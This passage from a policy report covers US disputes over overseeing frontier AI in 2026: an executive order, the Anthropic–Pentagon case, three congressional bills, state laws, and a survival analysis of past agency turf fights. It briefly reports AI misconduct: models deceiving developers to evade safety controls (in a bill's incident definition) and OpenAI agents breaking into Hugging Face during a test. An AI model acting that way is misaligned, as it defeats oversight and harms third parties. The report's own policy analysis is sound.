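The two approaches are legally compatible. Order 14409 rules out a licensing requirement only under its own section on frontier models, and another clause preserves every department's existing powers. Commerce therefore kept its export powers while Treasury, the NSA and CISA were inviting companies to volunteer. But the combination leaves a developer unsure whether showing officials a powerful model early will win their cooperation or give them grounds for an order.

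Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about how the military could use Anthropic's models. The company wanted assurances that nobody would use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might endanger military systems.

The courts have split because the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California found one designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for what Anthropic had said. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models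 was a security risk. On 13 October the company asked for a rehearing, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

The reasoning could apply well beyond Anthropic, since any developer that updates its models can influence them. It also fits poorly with the president's instructions. On 5 June, three days after Order 14409, Trump signed a memorandum telling the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their staff. The Pentagon was excluding Anthropic, one of the few companies that make such models, while Commerce had an agreement to test the company's products.

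In early December The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their work on cryptography and to limit any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency. Both companies had found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, and they had told the government first. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), published on 5 December, did not announce a pause. The companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks.

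The NSA has no general power to stop private research. The closest thing is a 1951 law that lets the government keep an invention secret when someone seeks a patent on it. The agency therefore had to ask for cooperation, though its old argument for keeping dangerous techniques secret also applies to AI.

NIST, by contrast, needs to learn about a weakness in one of its encryption standards early enough to replace the standard. If only a small group that answers to the NSA does the research, NIST will again depend on what the NSA chooses to tell it.

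### What three bills would change

Each of these disputes involves a power that Congress designed for something else. Three proposals before Congress would each create powers specifically for frontier AI and put a new regulator in the Commerce Department. Any of them would reverse Order 14409's choice of lead agencies, as the 1987 act reversed a directive that had favored the NSA.

| | FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act |
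|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Lori Trahan, a Democrat | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican | Adam Schiff, a Democrat |
| Stage | Introduced in the House in July, since revised | House discussion draft, 2 December | Introduced in the Senate, 3 December |
| Who tests models | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organizations |
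| What release requires | No binding federal safety standards, but the government can block a dangerous model | Meeting federal safety standards, and the commerce secretary can block a model | Government approval |

Under the MONITOR Act, a company would have to wait until the government approved its model, while under the FRONTIER Act it could go ahead unless the government objected. That difference would matter most when the regulator was short of staff, because an overworked office would delay safe models under the first bill and miss dangerous ones under the second.

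The FRONTIER Act has the longest history. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft from June. On 23 July Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the draft's section on frontier models as a separate bill with four cosponsors from both parties, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised version, though Trahan says they are still talking.

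The *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Representative Trahan's office, explains how the July version would have worked. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would write rules, register developers, receive incident reports and license the outside testers. Rules on what a company's safety plan must contain and how testers would qualify would be due within 180 days. A "critical safety incident" would include theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), loss of control, and cases outside a planned test where a model deceived its developer to get around safety controls.

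The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Government evaluators would test a model before its developer used it internally and before its release. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people and would face civil penalties for violations, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

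It is also the first bill to deal directly with AI that helps to build better AI. CAISSI could require a company to set and keep limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow or on the resources used to develop them. It could also require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that this would in effect let the center ban fully automated AI research.

They call SAFE the strongest of the three bills but consider its timetable its biggest problem. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, while most other provisions would take effect only after 18 months. Staffing may be just as difficult, because the government would need evaluators inside every frontier developer and would have to compete with those developers to hire them. CAISSI's present budget would not pay for many of them. The other two bills avoid some of that hiring by using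 outside testers, but someone would still have to check that the testers were competent and independent.

None of the three bills is close to becoming law, and like the CLARITY Act, they will lapse if this Congress does not pass them by early January. Democrats will then control both houses, but a bill will still need the president's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor, and the revised FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act have none. An earlier Senate attempt to write a bipartisan bill had stalled by late September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

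### The states and the federal effort to stop them

States have gone further than Congress. California, New York and Illinois have all enacted laws on frontier AI, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes as built around transparency, safety plans and incident reports. California's law, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. They must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if someone could soon be killed or injured. New York's law gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

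These laws let a state find out what a company is doing and punish it for hiding information or breaking its own plan. They do not give the state the power to approve a model before release. A company could comply by publishing a weak plan and following it.

The Trump administration has tried to remove state AI laws it considers burdensome. In December 2025 the president signed an order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In it, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states, and Commerce to identify objectionable laws and withhold some broadband money from states that had them. He also asked the FCC to consider a national disclosure standard that would override state ones, and the FTC to explain when the FTC Act overrides state laws.

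The order does not bind the states, so the Justice Department has to persuade a judge that a state law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute, and Congress has enacted almost nothing on frontier models. The FCC would have an even harder time blocking state AI laws, because its statute does not mention AI models and courts have already held that it could not stop California from regulating broadband after the agency gave up its own power to do so. The threat to withhold broadband money may be more persuasive, because a state could lose it without any ruling on its AI law.

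Congress could preempt state AI laws, and its main drafts for most of 2026 would have done so. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the June draft would have suspended state laws on the development of AI models for three years. A September Senate draft combined federal power to block unsafe models with an override of state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

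The three current proposals all leave stronger state laws in place. Jacobs called the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy said it left room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards. This makes a federal law much less appealing to the companies, because they would get a new federal regulator and still have to deal with state regulators.

### What no federal body can do

Most of the gaps exist because Congress has never granted the necessary power, though a few come from how the administration has set up its voluntary system.

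| Gap | The missing power | What exists instead |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | To demand a model, test it against a published standard and refuse release if it fails | Voluntary access for up to 30 days, backed by the threat of export orders |
| Models used only inside a lab | To inspect a model before its developer puts it to work | Order 14409 counts its 30 days back from a release to partners, so a model that never leaves the lab may never start the clock. California receives summaries of companies' own assessments |
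| Open weights, which anyone can download | To review a model before its developer publishes it, or to control the copies afterward | Requests to the developer. Export rules generally exempt information that is already public |
| Incident reporting | To make developers tell a federal agency when a model escapes their control or someone steals it | State laws, and federal crash reports for automated cars |
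| Dangers other than cyberattacks | To require tests for help with biological weapons, for example | CAISSI's agreements with companies |
| External auditors | To license auditors, set what they check and see their results | The Force's deadline of 31 December |
| AI that speeds up AI research | To limit the pace or require human oversight | Companies' own policies |
| Public evidence | To make agencies publish test results and give reasons for holding up a model | Whatever the White House or the company decides to disclose |

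## How long the disputes lasted and what settled them

In the older cases, gaps like those in AI oversight often lasted for years. The eight cases contain 17 separate disputes, because parts of the same case often ended at different times. By 5 December 2026, 11 disputes had reached a durable settlement and six were still open. A settlement counts as durable if it survived a change of administration or if a legislature wrote it into law.

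| Dispute and bodies | First clash | Interim settlement | Durable settlement | Time | What settled it | Gap left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock-index futures: SEC, CFTC | Nov 1975 | Dec 1981 | Jan 1983 | 7y 2m | Agreement, then statute | Single-stock futures illegal until 2000 |
| Swaps: CFTC against Treasury, Federal Reserve, SEC | May 1998 | Dec 2000 | Dec 2000 | 2y 7m | Statute | Most swaps until 2010 |
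| Crypto: SEC, CFTC | Jul 2017 | Mar 2026 | Open | 9y 4m so far | Joint interpretation (interim) | Exchanges selling tokens directly |
| Broadband: FCC, FTC | Feb 2015 | Nov 2015 | Jan 2025 | 9y 10m | Court | Openly blocking or slowing websites |
| Drone safety: FAA, NTSB judge | Mar 2014 | Nov 2014 | Dec 2017 | 3y 9m | Statute | Privacy |
| Low drone flights: FAA, states, cities | Dec 2015 | Sep 2017, in Newton only | Open | 11y so far | Court, for one city | No agreed limit to local control |
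| Disabling drones: federal agencies, local police | Aug 2020 | Dec 2025 | Dec 2025 | 5y 4m | Statute, expiring in 2031 | Few trained officers |
| Anti-drone lasers: FAA, Pentagon, border agency | Feb 2026 | Mar 2026 | Open | 10m so far | Agreement on tests (interim) | No rule for a deadlock |
| Remote prescribing: DEA, HHS, state boards | Oct 2008 | Mar 2020 | Open | 18y 2m so far | Emergency waiver (interim) | Telehealth platforms |
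| Telehealth in Texas: medical board, courts | Jul 2011 | May 2015 | May 2017 | 5y 10m | State statute | None found |
| 5G and altimeters: FCC, FAA | Nov 2021 | Jan 2022 | Mar 2023 | 1y 4m | Carriers' promises | No binding limits until 2030 |
| Weather satellites: FCC, NOAA, NASA | Nov 2017 | Late 2024 | Late 2024 | About 7y | International limits | Strictest limit waits until 2027 |
| Ligado: FCC, NTIA, Pentagon | Dec 2019 | None | Open | 7y so far | Nothing yet | No agreed test of harm to GPS |
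| Engineered organisms: FDA, EPA, Agriculture | Dec 1984 | Jun 1986 | Jun 1986 | 1y 6m | White House plan | Some engineered plants |
| Cultured meat: FDA, Agriculture | Jun 2018 | Mar 2019 | Mar 2019 | 9m | Agreement | None found |
| Engineered livestock: FDA, Agriculture | Dec 2020 | None | Open | 6y so far | Nothing; the FDA kept the work | None found |
| Computer security: NSA, Commerce | Sep 1984 | Jan 1988 | Jan 1988 | 3y 4m | Statute | Too few experts at NIST |

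Some of these entries are debatable, especially broadband, where no hostile administration has yet tested the 2025 ruling, and crypto, where Congress has settled only stablecoins. The table omits the fight over gas futures because neither gas nor futures was new, and the fight over encryption exports because it had no clear start.

### Estimating the typical time

The median length of the 11 settled disputes is three years and nine months. That is too short an estimate of how long disputes typically last, because it leaves out the six still open, which include some of the longest. Counting those six as if they were settled today raises the median to five years and ten months, though they will run longer than that assumes.

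Some disputes are still open, so their full length is unknown. Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, and they handle it with the Kaplan-Meier method. Applied to disputes, the method counts an open dispute for as long as it has lasted so far and then removes it from the count. If *n* disputes have lasted at least a certain time and one of them ends at that point, the estimated share still open falls to (*n* − 1)/*n* of what it was before.

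| Time since first clash | Dispute that ended | Disputes still in the count | Share still open afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9m | Cultured meat | 17 | 16/17 = 94.1% |
| 1y 4m | Altimeters | 15 | 94.1% × 14/15 = 87.8% |
| 1y 6m | Engineered organisms | 14 | × 13/14 = 81.6% |
| 2y 7m | Swaps | 13 | × 12/13 = 75.3% |
| 3y 4m | Computer security | 12 | × 11/12 = 69.0% |
| 3y 9m | Drone safety | 11 | × 10/11 = 62.7% |
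| 5y 4m | Disabling drones | 10 | × 9/10 = 56.5% |
| 5y 10m | Telehealth in Texas | 9 | × 8/9 = 50.2% |
| About 7y | Weather satellites | 7 | × 6/7 = 43.0% |
| 7y 2m | Stock-index futures | 5 | × 4/5 = 34.4% |
| 9y 10m | Broadband | 3 | × 2/3 = 22.9% |

The count falls from 17 to 15 after the first row because the cultured meat dispute has ended and the laser dispute, only ten months old, drops out. The livestock, Ligado and crypto disputes drop out later in the same way.

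The disputes lasted an estimated median of seven years, the first point at which fewer than half were still open. The share still open had already fallen to 50.2% at five years and ten months, so a small change in the data could lower the estimate by more than a year. Interim settlements came much sooner, after a median of three years and four months.

The median also depends on the start dates chosen. One could date the futures dispute from February 1981, when the SEC approved the options that led to the lawsuit, because the contracts it had objected to in 1975 had been trading anyway. The median would then drop to five years and ten months. One could also date the drone safety dispute from 2007, when the FAA first claimed power over commercial drones. The median stays at seven years if only the drone date changes or if both dates change.

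Several disputes from one case are hardly independent evidence, but using only the earliest dispute in each of the eight cases again gives a median of seven years. With only eight disputes, though, one debatable date can nearly halve the result. Moving the start of the futures dispute to 1981 now cuts the median to three years and nine months.

Even with all 17 disputes, a standard 95% confidence interval for the median length runs from roughly three to ten years, and that interval assumes a random sample. These disputes are not a random sample, because they are well known partly for being hard to settle. Disputes that agencies resolved quickly and informally left no lawsuits to study, so the true median for all disputes is probably shorter.

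### Speed, durability and gaps

The fastest durable settlements were the agreement on cultured meat and the carriers' promises on altimeters, followed by the White House plan for biotechnology. The disputes over cultured meat and biotechnology were easier to settle because each agency mostly kept the work it already did. Reagan acted just as quickly in a harder case with his 1984 directive, which gave the NSA civilian work, but Congress took that work back.

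Legislatures produced six of the 11 durable settlements, taking from two years and seven months to more than seven years. No agency could undo these laws, though Congress later changed some of them. Congress also created the largest gaps, in single-stock futures and swaps.

Only one durable settlement, the one on broadband, came directly from a court, and it took the longest to reach. Courts also did much to end other disputes indirectly. A ruling against the FAA returned the question of drone registration to Congress, and an injunction against the Texas board preceded the state's new law.

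Pressure on companies worked fastest in an emergency. It produced the first altimeter deal in 11 weeks, but the deal consisted only of voluntary, temporary promises.

Congress did not end any of these disputes by merging the agencies. Freeman and Rossi note that in 2008 the Treasury proposed combining the SEC and the CFTC. Congress kept the two agencies separate in 2010, after a financial crisis.

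### Do agreements between agencies hold?

One plausible rule is that a memorandum of understanding between agencies holds if statutes already divide the work, or if Congress later writes the agreement into law. Statutes already divided the work covered by the cultured-meat agreement, and Congress later enacted the Shad-Johnson accord on futures. The 2021 agreement on engineered livestock met neither condition and had little effect.

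Spectrum disputes are evidence against the rule. The law gives the FCC and NTIA separate groups of users, yet their 2003 memorandum failed in the hardest disputes. GAO found that the agencies had not updated it in almost 20 years. The memorandum called for the agencies' heads to meet twice a year. According to TV Technology's *FCC, NTIA Establish a Spectrum Coordination Initiative*, when the agencies announced regular talks, they said they would "reinstate" high-level meetings, which suggests the meetings had lapsed.

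Permits for power lines on federal land are another counterexample, from outside the eight cases. In 2005 Congress told the Energy Department to coordinate them, and nine agencies signed a memorandum of understanding the next year. Freeman and Rossi report that the memorandum had little effect and that companies still had to go from one agency to the next. A new agreement in 2009 set deadlines and provided for a combined review.

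The NSA's 1989 memorandum with NIST is an exception. It went further than Congress had intended, but the agencies still followed it, probably because NIST needed the NSA's expertise.

Compatible statutes therefore help, but both agencies also need a reason to keep cooperating. The SEC and the CFTC have one now, because their leaders agree about crypto and answer to the same president.

### What courts decide

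Courts seem more willing to say that an agency lacks power than to say which agency should have it. A company that sues over a fine usually needs only a ruling that the agency lacked the power to impose it. The D.C. Circuit did not have to name another regulator when it ruled that the FCC could not discipline Comcast, or when it struck down the FAA's registration rule for drone hobbyists.

The futures cases are the main evidence against this claim. In 1982 and 1989 the Seventh Circuit ruled that the CFTC, not the SEC, had power over a product. *FTC v. AT&T Mobility* also counts against it. In that case, the Ninth Circuit confirmed in 2018 that the FTC had power over the parts of AT&T's business that were not common carriage. Public Citizen reports Catherine Sharkey as saying that courts have accepted "carving out discrete fiefdoms" for agencies whose powers overlap, which also suggests that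 courts are willing to choose between agencies.

In these cases Congress had written a rule that excluded one agency. No such rule covers ordinary crypto trading, so judges in crypto cases never had to choose between the SEC and the CFTC.

Naming a winner did not guarantee a workable result, since nobody could legally sell the disputed options after the 1982 ruling.

### When Congress acts

Another common claim is that Congress acts only after a court loss, a deadline or an accident. Congress restored drone registration within seven months after the FAA lost in court. Ryan Haight's death led to the 2008 law on online prescribing, and the financial crisis led to the regulation of swaps.

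But Congress also acted without any of these. It passed the Computer Security Act because it objected to a presidential directive, and it passed the 2000 law on swaps after a joint recommendation by the agencies.

More often, Congress did not settle the dispute even after one of these events. The FCC lost in court in 2010 and 2014, but Congress still did not say which legal category broadband belonged in. FTX customers lost access to billions of dollars, yet the Senate has not passed a law for crypto exchanges. StarLink led to nationwide recalls but no new statute on engineered crops.

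Deadlines often led only to new deadlines. Congress extended the federal power to disable drones nine times before letting it lapse, and it has repeatedly extended Medicare's telehealth rules. Both drone settlements eventually passed as part of annual defense bills, and having those bills available may have mattered more than the events that drew attention to the problem.

### Does coordination work?

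Researchers know more about the harms of divided authority than about which remedies work. The best statistical evidence comes from *Regulatory Fragmentation* (Kalmenovitz, Lowry and Volkova, 2022). It used software to sort the text of the Federal Register, where agencies publish rules and notices, into 100 topics, and measured how widely the work on each topic was spread among agencies from 1994 to 2019. It then used companies' annual reports to estimate how much each topic mattered to each firm.

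Firms that faced more divided regulation had higher overhead costs and lower productivity, profits and growth. These effects were significantly weaker where agencies had written documents together. In the version published in 2025, Kalmenovitz and colleagues attribute more of the harm to inconsistent requirements than to duplicate ones.

That is encouraging for coordination, but the study did not randomly assign agencies to cooperate. Most policymaking between agencies is voluntary, according to *When we walk in the White House, we’re joined at the hip*, so agencies may cooperate mainly where they already agree. The study also measured costs to companies but not any harm to the public that a second regulator prevented.

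GAO's *2026 Annual Report* shows how often officials follow its advice on overlapping programs and wasteful spending. Since 2011, agencies have fully carried out 74% of GAO's recommendations, and Congress has fully acted on 43% of the matters GAO raised with it. GAO puts the financial benefits at about $774.3 billion but calls the underlying figures "rough estimates". The total doesn't measure how well coordination works, because it includes benefits from ordinary cost-cutting and tax measures.

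The report also describes a lapse in coordination between two of the health department's programs, one that prepares local health departments for emergencies and one that prepares hospitals. The department had formal ways to coordinate them before 2020 but none by 2026.

The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work, adopted a recommendation on shared responsibilities in June 2012. Its background report, *Improving Coordination of Related Agency Responsibilities*, proposed that agencies write coordination policies, share good practices, evaluate at least some of their arrangements and track the costs and results.

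The Administrative Conference of the United States returned to the subject in June 2026. Its *Adoption of Recommendations* (2026) reports hundreds of agreements between agencies with related duties, but no uniform way to negotiate or monitor them. The conference advised agencies to name an official to manage each agreement and to include procedures for resolving disputes, measures of progress, and an end date or regular reviews. Most of this advice is sensible, but the recommendations include little evidence on how often such agreements succeed.

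Congress can also require agencies to coordinate. Shah warns in *Congress's Agency Coordination* (2018) that such requirements may blur accountability within the executive branch and make agencies more independent of the president.

### Overlap as insurance

Some overlap between agencies may be worth keeping. The political scientist Martin Landau made the classic argument for it in 1969, drawing on how engineers build reliable machines from unreliable parts. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable* (2022) quotes his point that steadily adding spare parts reduces the risk of failure exponentially.

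Suppose an agency misses 10% of dangerous products. If a second, equally good agency checks independently, only 1% will get past both (0.1 × 0.1). A third such agency would reduce that to 0.1%, at about the same extra cost as the second.

Freeman and Rossi give the example of an offshore oil rig, where a Coast Guard inspection might catch a danger the main regulator missed. They add that dividing power may make it harder for an industry to win over its regulators, because it has to lobby more of them.

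The calculation assumes that the agencies fail independently, but two agencies that rely on the same company's data may make the same mistake. Each may also do less because it expects the other to act. If sharing the work raises each agency's miss rate from 10% to 32%, the two together miss about 10%, no better than one agency alone. Freeman and Rossi cite the law professor Jason Marisam's argument that neglect of this kind is the most common result of giving two agencies the same power. Marisam's *Duplicative Delegations* (2011) still concludes that some duplication is worth tolerating, because removing all of it would also have drawbacks.

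The cases support both views. When the FCC's action against AT&T for slowing connections stalled, the FTC continued its own lawsuit and won $60 million. Three agencies had some power over StarLink corn, but a campaign group found the contamination before any of them did. NIST had the legal right to check the NSA's encryption designs but too few experts to do it well, so the second check was often missing in practice.

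Overlap is less useful when both agencies have to approve a product. If each wrongly rejects 10% of safe products, and their mistakes are independent, together they will reject 19%. New stock-index futures faced this problem until 2000, when the SEC lost its veto over them.

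## What the record predicts for AI oversight

The United States is having three separate disputes over AI, about who tests frontier models, how agencies such as the FDA and the SEC divide responsibility for AI products, and how much the states can regulate. The older cases suggest a different ending for each. The probabilities in the table are rough judgments that start from the record, in which an estimated 37% of disputes reached a durable settlement within five years.

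| | Testing frontier models | AI products in regulated fields | Federal and state power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest precedents | Computer security | Biotechnology, cultured meat | Car emissions, nutrition labels, broadband |
| Likeliest settlement | A statute giving Commerce civilian tests and the NSA classified ones | Each agency keeps its own products and signs agreements where two fields meet | A statute replacing some state rules on developing models, but not on using them |
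| When | Late 2027 to the end of 2030 (55%) | Nine months to three years after a formal clash (75%) | Late 2027 to the end of 2030 (45%) |
| Gap likely to remain | Too few government evaluators | General-purpose assistants | Harmful uses in states with no law |
| What would prove it wrong | No statute by then, or one that puts another agency in charge | Two agencies still claiming one product after three years, or a single regulator for all AI products | No statute by then, or a ban on most state AI laws |

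### Who tests frontier models

Presidents Reagan and Trump each issued an order that gave the NSA a leading role in civilian technology and reduced the role of Commerce's standards agency. Congress took three years and four months to reverse Reagan's directive. If it took as long to reverse Trump's Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, the reversal would come in October 2029.

Congress may find this harder than it did in 1987, when lawmakers were defending a role that Commerce already had by statute. No statute gives CAISI its job, and other departments are also candidates for it. A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, as introduced, would have the Energy Department start a testing program within 90 days. Congress would also receive a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days, according to *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* by MIRI, a research institute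 that warns about superintelligent AI. The plan could propose licensing or a new agency. A House bill sponsored by Ted Lieu would let Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

Commerce is still the agency most likely to oversee AI, because the FRONTIER, SAFE AI and MONITOR bills would all put the regulator there. Until one of them passes, the president's arrangement stays in force. The next president could keep it, which would end the dispute without a statute.

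If Commerce wins, it will probably get the authority before the staff, as NIST did in 1988. Some bills would deal with this by licensing private testers, but that industry barely exists. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of one developer's plan for federal rules, notes that there are only about five frontier labs, so government testers might be faster and more independent. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* also recommends that the government do the testing at first. Under its proposal, private firms could gradually take over, but officials would keep the power to act themselves.

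That is the better plan if the government can hire the testers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant, but an agency of more than 2,000 people supports them. CAISI's budget could not fund anything on that scale.

### Products that already have a regulator

The FDA already reviews software that looks for tumors in X-rays, so Congress does not need to find a regulator for it. The 1986 biotechnology plan and the 2019 agreement on cultured meat suggest that agencies keep authority over the kinds of products they already regulate. The first settlement took 18 months and the second took nine. The White House can also now impose a common reading of the law on the SEC and the FTC, which should make agreements easier to reach.

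General-purpose assistants fit this pattern badly. A person might ask the same program about a drug dose, a share price and a job applicant. The FDA's power over software depends largely on the use its maker intends. A company that says its assistant is not for diagnosis may stay outside the FDA's rules, even if many people ask it about their symptoms. The FTC could sue if the company lied about the product, but no agency would routinely check whether the medical advice was right. The StarLink license had the same weakness because it depended on a limit on use that nobody enforced.

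Agencies also have less room to stretch old laws than they had in 1986, two years after *Chevron*. An agency that now claims authority over a chatbot under a law written for medical devices will have to persuade a judge that its reading of the law is the best one.

### When Congress overrides the states

*When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, finds three main reasons Congress overrode state rules on earlier technologies: to prevent conflicting state laws from splitting a national market, to stop one state from setting policy for everyone, and to use expertise that only the federal government had.

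| Field | What prompted Congress | What Congress did |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Crashes between military and civilian planes flying under separate rules | Created the agency that became the FAA in 1958, and barred state rules on airline "rates, routes, or services" in 1978 |
| Car emissions | California set limits, then New York and Pennsylvania considered their own | Overrode state rules in 1967, but let California seek waivers |
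| Nutrition labels | Many states considered labeling bills in the late 1980s | Set strict national rules that states could enforce but not change |
| Labels on engineered food | Vermont required labels, and about half the states had similar proposals | Replaced state rules with a much weaker national one, less than a month after Vermont's took effect |
| Drugs and medical devices | A need for scientific expertise, and some well-known accidents | Gradually expanded the FDA's authority and limited state rules |
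| Nuclear power | A need for expertise, and reactor accidents in 1961 and 1966 | Created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission |

In these cases Congress usually replaced the state rules with a federal one. The Supreme Court requires this, because Congress cannot forbid states to legislate unless it also regulates private conduct itself. The major laws typically had support from both parties, and they passed when an industry feared a growing number of state rules more than a single federal one. Fu and Phillips-Robins think the best time for Congress to act is after state laws start to conflict but before they become entrenched. Congress rarely took over a whole field, and it often later moved the boundary between federal and state authority.

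A September 2025 paper concluded that AI did not yet need broad federal preemption of state laws. States had passed 107 AI laws in 2024, but most were narrow. For example, 22 states had banned AI-generated sexual images of children or of people who had not consented. Only Colorado had put sweeping duties on developers. The case for federal rules was strongest for the development of general-purpose models, which companies sell nationwide and which may pose national security risks.

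Since then, California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier models. According to METR's *Frontier AI Regulations*, New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and closely resembles California's, but requires faster incident reporting and more detailed safety plans. Developers therefore face duplicate paperwork more than conflicting requirements. AI is getting closer to the point at which Congress has tended to act, but may not have reached it yet.

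The study is a better guide to how Congress preempts state law than to how often it does so. Congress acted in all six fields studied, so the study offers little evidence about conflicts Congress left alone. For example, Congress has never decided how high a city's control over drones extends or whether states can impose net neutrality.

### Two failed votes and a trade

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing almost any state law that regulated AI. Such a bill can pass the Senate by a simple majority, but only if its provisions mainly concern money. To meet that condition, the Senate Commerce Committee tied the moratorium to federal broadband funds, as Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* explains. Senators later shortened the moratorium to five years and added exceptions. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium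 from the bill.

In *AI Federalism*, Bullock (2025) argues that the moratorium was unprecedented because it would have removed so many state laws without replacing them. Even the 1978 airline law, which also reduced federal regulation, left in place state laws on lost luggage, airport zoning and much else. Bullock compares the moratorium to deciding who should regulate electricity a few years after its invention. Cities regulated power companies first, states began taking over in 1907, and Congress put interstate wholesale sales under federal regulation in 1935, after alternating current had made long-distance transmission practical.

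In November 2025 Republicans tried to add preemption of state AI laws to the annual defense bill, earlier versions of which Congress had used to settle two disputes over drones. They failed again, and Trump turned to an executive order in December.

The 2026 drafts offered federal rules in exchange for preempting state laws. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan argued for a single national system in *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), published with their June draft. That draft would have paused some state laws for three years, and Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling" (quoted in *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Washington Examiner). Bullock preferred the June draft to any earlier federal plan for frontier safety but thought its sweeping preemption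 would still make it do more harm than good (*Congress Should Do Something*, 2026). The September Senate draft added a duty of care for AI companies, as Stan reported, but it too would have overridden state laws.

The three current bills leave stronger state laws in place. That will suit many Democrats, but Trump can veto a bill that leaves companies facing both federal and state rules. Democrats can block another broad moratorium on state laws. If anything passes, it will probably be a compromise that preempts state rules only on subjects the new federal law covers. For example, a federal deadline for reporting incidents might replace the different ones in California and New York, while state laws on hiring software stayed in force.

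This settlement is less likely than one on testing, because Congress could pass a testing law without overriding any state laws. Either way, the question of who regulates uses of AI will probably remain unsettled well into the 2030s, with people's protection depending on where they live.

### Reasons to expect a faster settlement

AI has already caused the kind of incident that sometimes prompts Congress to act. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs complained that companies' models were hacking other companies' systems when her office released the outline of the SAFE AI Act. The public also seems ready for regulation. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites a survey in which 65% of Americans, including 53% of Republicans, said the government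 had done too little to regulate AI.

So far, though, the president has responded to incidents and new capabilities faster than Congress has. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. Bullock describes a remarkable shift afterward among administration officials, who had dismissed national security concerns about AI for months. Order 14409 followed about two months later. Presidential control will probably keep producing quick interim settlements that the next president can undo.

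Companies are also asking for federal rules, though they may want weaker ones than Congress does. In October, someone leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Its provisions would apply only where at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage were at stake, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make it legally harder than it is now to prevent a dangerous release. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that Anthropic said it would revise the draft.

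Manufacturers supported nutrition labels because they got a single national rule in return, and their support helped Congress reach agreement. AI companies have less reason to support a bill that leaves state laws in place.

### Reasons to expect a slower one

Congress has enacted very little on AI. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list of bills, showed one enacted law by mid-June, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which deals with intimate images posted without consent. From January, a bill will need support from a Democratic Congress and a Republican president. In June the White House was still skeptical of strict requirements for companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

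General-purpose AI systems make agreement harder because so many committees can claim jurisdiction over them. The bills on testing and emergency shutdowns alone involve Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security. Two committees were enough to slow the CLARITY Act, and seven had a stake in anti-drone powers.

Secrecy reduces the usual pressure on agencies to settle. When the SEC and the CFTC fought over futures, traders knew about the dispute and the exchanges could sue. But outsiders cannot read the NSA's classified test for frontier models, and a developer that agrees to delay a release has little to challenge in court. A dispute between agencies that test models might go unnoticed until something went wrong, as the dispute over the laser at El Paso did.

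The end of judicial deference to agencies could either speed up or delay a settlement. Bold uses of old statutes are now riskier, so officials have a reason to ask Congress for clear powers. But if Congress doesn't respond, lawsuits could keep a dispute open for years. On balance, the reasons for speed are stronger in testing, where the president and much of Congress now want the government involved, so the forecast for testing is 55%, above the historical rate. The forecast for state power is only slightly above that rate because the two sides want opposite things.

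### Eighteen months in AI

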